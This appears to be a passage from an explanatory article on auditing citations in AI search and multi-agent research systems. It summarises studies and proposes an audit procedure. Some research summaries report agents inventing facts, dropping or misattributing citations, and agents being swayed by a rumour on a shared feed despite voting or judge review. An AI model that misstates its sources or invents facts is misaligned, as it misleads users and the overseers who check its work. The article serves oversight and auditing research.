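Abbas and colleagues also found that an automatic check of whether the passages supported a claim did no better than chance at identifying claims the model made from memory. They argue that no check of support can do this, because a model picks a citation that agrees with what it remembers. That is true in ordinary use, but in their test the edited passages contradicted the remembered claims, so a good checker should have caught them. The result is also evidence that the checker was weak.

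Removing a page is another way to test its influence, but copies can hide the effect. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one source at a time, generates several new answers, and counts the source as influential only if the answer changes. If five travel sites carry the same entry, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the five together decided the answer, so an auditor should remove all the copies at once.

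### Removing entities from a graph

In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) studied agents that searched a knowledge graph, visiting 10 to 12 entities per question but citing only about two. The researchers chose 30 questions from the 2WikiMultiHopQA benchmark, dropped five that the language model could answer without the graph, and reran the rest after removing different entities.

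One agent searched freely, the evidence-first agent had to submit its evidence for checking before answering, and the visited-only agent could cite only entities it had visited. The table shows how many of the 25 answers were right. The figures for random removal are averages, rounded to whole questions.

| Removed from the graph | Free agent | Evidence-first | Visited-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 20 | 18 |
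| Cited entities | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| The same number of random uncited items | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Entities visited but not cited | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| Everything except the cited entities | 17 | 7 | 6 |

Removing the cited entities turned 13 of the free agent's right answers wrong and three of its wrong answers right. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time, so the citations pointed to evidence that affected its answers.

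The evidence about uncited entities is much weaker. The free agent got two fewer answers right when they were removed, and two more when random items were removed instead. Removing uncited entities changed 32% of its answers, compared with 31% for random removal. All three agents did somewhat worse without the uncited entities, which fits the researchers' view that these entities influence answers, but 25 questions are too few to measure an effect this small.

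The cited entities alone were often not enough, especially for the two agents with stricter citation rules. This was partly because the agents needed uncited entities to navigate the graph. When the researchers kept the whole graph but blocked the text attached to uncited entities, the three agents got 18, 15 and 16 answers right. A high-degree entity such as Austria could also direct a search without being cited, so the trail for a graph search should include the path.

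### Finding the agent that made the error

Research systems often divide the work among several agents. Searchers collect and summarise pages, researchers write notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A citation can be lost at any handover, so the report might include a fact from the association's list but cite only the booking site.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, locate such errors by comparing each agent's output with its own input. A language model looks for text in the input that supports a sentence, then checks the citations. It can find four kinds of error:

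- The input doesn't support the sentence (a hallucination).
- The sentence relies on input that had no citation.
- The sentence has no citation, although its input had one.
- The sentence has citations, but they don't cover everything it relies on.

The method traces a faulty sentence in the final report backward, starting with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator made no error, the trace moves to the agent that supplied the text, and continues until it reaches an error or an original page.

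The researchers applied this to three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. The table shows the percentage of sampled outputs with an error.

| Agent's job | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting snippets from a page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Summarising search results | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Writing research notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Writing chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
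| Assembling the report (orchestrator) | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents that worked on one page at a time made the fewest errors. AI-Q's summaries, which combined several pages, were far worse than the other two systems' single-page summaries. The systems also used different models for different agents, so the agents' tasks may not explain all the differences.

The orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and 100% in TrajectoryKit's. These shares probably overstate its role, because the method stops at the first error it finds while working backwards. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator.

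People who classified 50 sentences by hand agreed with the method on 76% of them, so it is better at showing where a system tends to fail than at judging a single case. The method also can't detect errors already on the web page, since an agent that accurately repeats a booking site's mistake passes every check.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes on AI-Q. In one, they instructed the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and in the other, they gave it snippets from the pages in place of the researchers' notes. With either fix, the share of claims with supporting citations rose by about five percentage points, from 64.5%. The test covered 50 tasks and each figure had a standard error of about four points, so chance could explain the gains.

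### The same request, different citations

An overseer can't reliably recover a missing source trail by repeating the request. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent Google's research agent the same cybersecurity request ten times and used the Jaccard coefficient to measure the overlap in each of the 45 pairs of reports.

The median overlap between reports was just over 0.01 for citations and about 0.12 for entities such as companies, products and hacker groups. A typical report cited 79 web addresses and named 162 entities, so two reports of that size would share about two addresses and 35 entities. The reports overlapped most on countries and hacker groups, which come from short, well-known lists, and least on products and techniques.

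The test covered one agent and one request. It counted two addresses for the same page as different pages. It also can't show whether the agent found different pages each time or chose differently among the same ones.

Reports can share few cited pages and still rely heavily on one site. Suppose each report on Austrian hotels cites eight pages picked at random from a booking site's 1,000, plus one page from each of two sites that no other report cites. The booking site supplies 80% of every report's citations, but two reports will rarely share a page. Even their domain overlap is only 0.2, because they cite five domains between them and share one.

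The Jaccard coefficient misses this because it counts each domain once, however many citations it has. A better measure here adds up, over all domains, the smaller of the two reports' shares:

shared reliance = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of citations that go to domain i in the two reports. The result in this example is 0.8.

Tests of AI search engines also show that the sources they cite change often, while citations remain highly concentrated among a small share of sources. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found that the sources cited from one day to the next overlapped by 34% to 42% on average, with Gini coefficients of 0.67 to 0.78. Across repeated runs, Sielinski found that the cited domains overlapped by about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity.

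Such figures are comparable only if they use the same unit and the same number of runs. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* gives the probability that a source appears at least once in k runs as 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ, where π is its probability of appearing in one run. If π = 0.3, the probability over three runs is 66%, so pooling runs before comparing them makes a system look more stable.

### Counting origins

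Pages can share an origin even when they are on different domains. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had all passed a correctness check. Of these, 33.2% cited several pages whose support came from too few independent origins. When only one origin exists, the answer should say so, and an auditor shouldn't penalise it for lacking a second.

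Comparing texts finds many copies. Metales and colleagues divided news articles into overlapping five-word sequences and linked two articles if the Jaccard coefficient of their sequences was about 0.6 or more. They then classified 150 of the linked pairs:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both carried the same news agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets had the same owner | 40 |
| One outlet licensed the other's material, or both licensed it | 22 |
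| Both reproduced a press release | 8 |
| One site republished the other's article | 1 |
| False match, such as two login pages | 27 |

Ignoring lines that appeared in at least 20 articles removed most of the false matches, but also removed seven real ones. Text comparison misses copies that a language model has reworded, so an auditor also needs to check credits, links, ownership and dates. Shared mistakes are also evidence of copying, since two sites are unlikely to publish the same wrong telephone number independently.

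*Infini-News* (2026) offers a searchable archive of 1.3 billion news articles, which can help find where a quotation or statistic first appeared. The earliest copy in an archive may not be the original, which might never have been online.

### Ten citations, two origins

Suppose an answer says that a guesthouse in Graz has a step-free room and cites ten pages on ten domains.

| Citations | How the page got the information | Origin |
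|---|---|---|
| 1: booking site | The guesthouse's owner filled in a form | Owner's form |
| 2–5: four travel sites | They import the booking site's data | Owner's form |
| 6: second booking site | The same company runs it from the same database | Owner's form |
| 7: travel blog | A language model reworded citation 3 | Owner's form |
| 8: disability association | A member visited and measured the entrance | Association's visit |
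| 9: city tourist office | It republishes the association's list | Association's visit |
| 10: local newspaper | It quotes the association | Association's visit |

Text comparison would probably connect citations 1 through 6, and perhaps 8 and 9. The auditor would need other clues, such as a link or a named source, for the blog and the newspaper.

The ten citations come from ten different domains, so the Gini coefficient is 0 and the effective number of sources is 10. But seven of the citations trace back to one origin and three to another, so the effective number of origins is 1 / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 1.7. If each origin is right 70% of the time, the earlier formula for agreeing sources gives 84% confidence for two origins, compared with more than 99.9% for ten independent sources.

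The two origins also differ in quality. The owner has a reason to say yes, while the association measured the entrance. If the association had telephoned the owner instead, all ten citations would have one origin.

### Does concentration help or hinder oversight?

Relying on few sources makes checking quicker. If each source takes ten minutes to check, 600 answers that all depend on one source require ten minutes of checking, compared with 100 hours if each depends on a different source.

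When many answers rely on one source, the risk is that a single fault affects them all. Suppose there are 600 answers and each source has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong answers is six, whether the answers rely on one source or each has its own independent source. But with 600 independent sources, the number will usually be between 2 and 11, while with one source there is a 99% chance that no answers are wrong and a 1% chance that all 600 are.

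The chances may not be equal in practice. Someone who wants to influence the answers has more reason to pressure, buy or hack the source that 600 of them depend on. But a prominent source also has more readers, who may notice its faults sooner. Concentration is therefore easier to accept when somebody regularly checks the dominant source and a second origin is available for important claims.

Having several agents check a claim doesn't replace finding a second, independent source. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when they took a majority vote or had a judge review the material. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added. If a source later proves wrong, this record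 shows which conclusions to correct.

### Running the audit

1. **Log each stage during the run.** Save the queries, results, opened pages and citations, with the date and the text the model received. In a system with several agents, also save what each one passed on. Test the log by running a request whose searches are known and checking that it includes uncited pages. Logs contain users' questions, so the operator must limit who can read them and how long they are kept.
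2. **Trace pages to their origins.** Group copies automatically, then have a person check the largest groups and the pages behind important claims. Mark an origin as unknown if the evidence runs out, because treating unknown pages as independent would inflate the count.
3. **Count independent origins.** Do this for each claim, and also find the share of all answers that depend on each origin. The first count shows which claims have weak support, and the second shows how far one fault could spread.
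4. **Sample claims.** Check whether the cited passage supports each one and whether the claim is true. If 100 randomly chosen claims contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Include extra claims from rarely used origins, because a simple random sample may contain hardly any, and weight the results when estimating the overall rate.
5. **Remove sources and rerun.** Use the source-removal test, including its control source, but remove every page from one origin together. Also rerun some answers unchanged to measure random variation. Score correctness, citations and influence separately, as *ProvenAI* (2026) does.

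Suppose 100 answers cite the booking site's data. Rerunning the system with nothing removed changes 12 of them, removing the control source changes 14, and removing the booking site and all its copies changes 35. The booking site's data then influences roughly 21 more answers than the control source does. A source can have a large influence because it is right, so the auditor still has to check whether the changed answers are better or worse.
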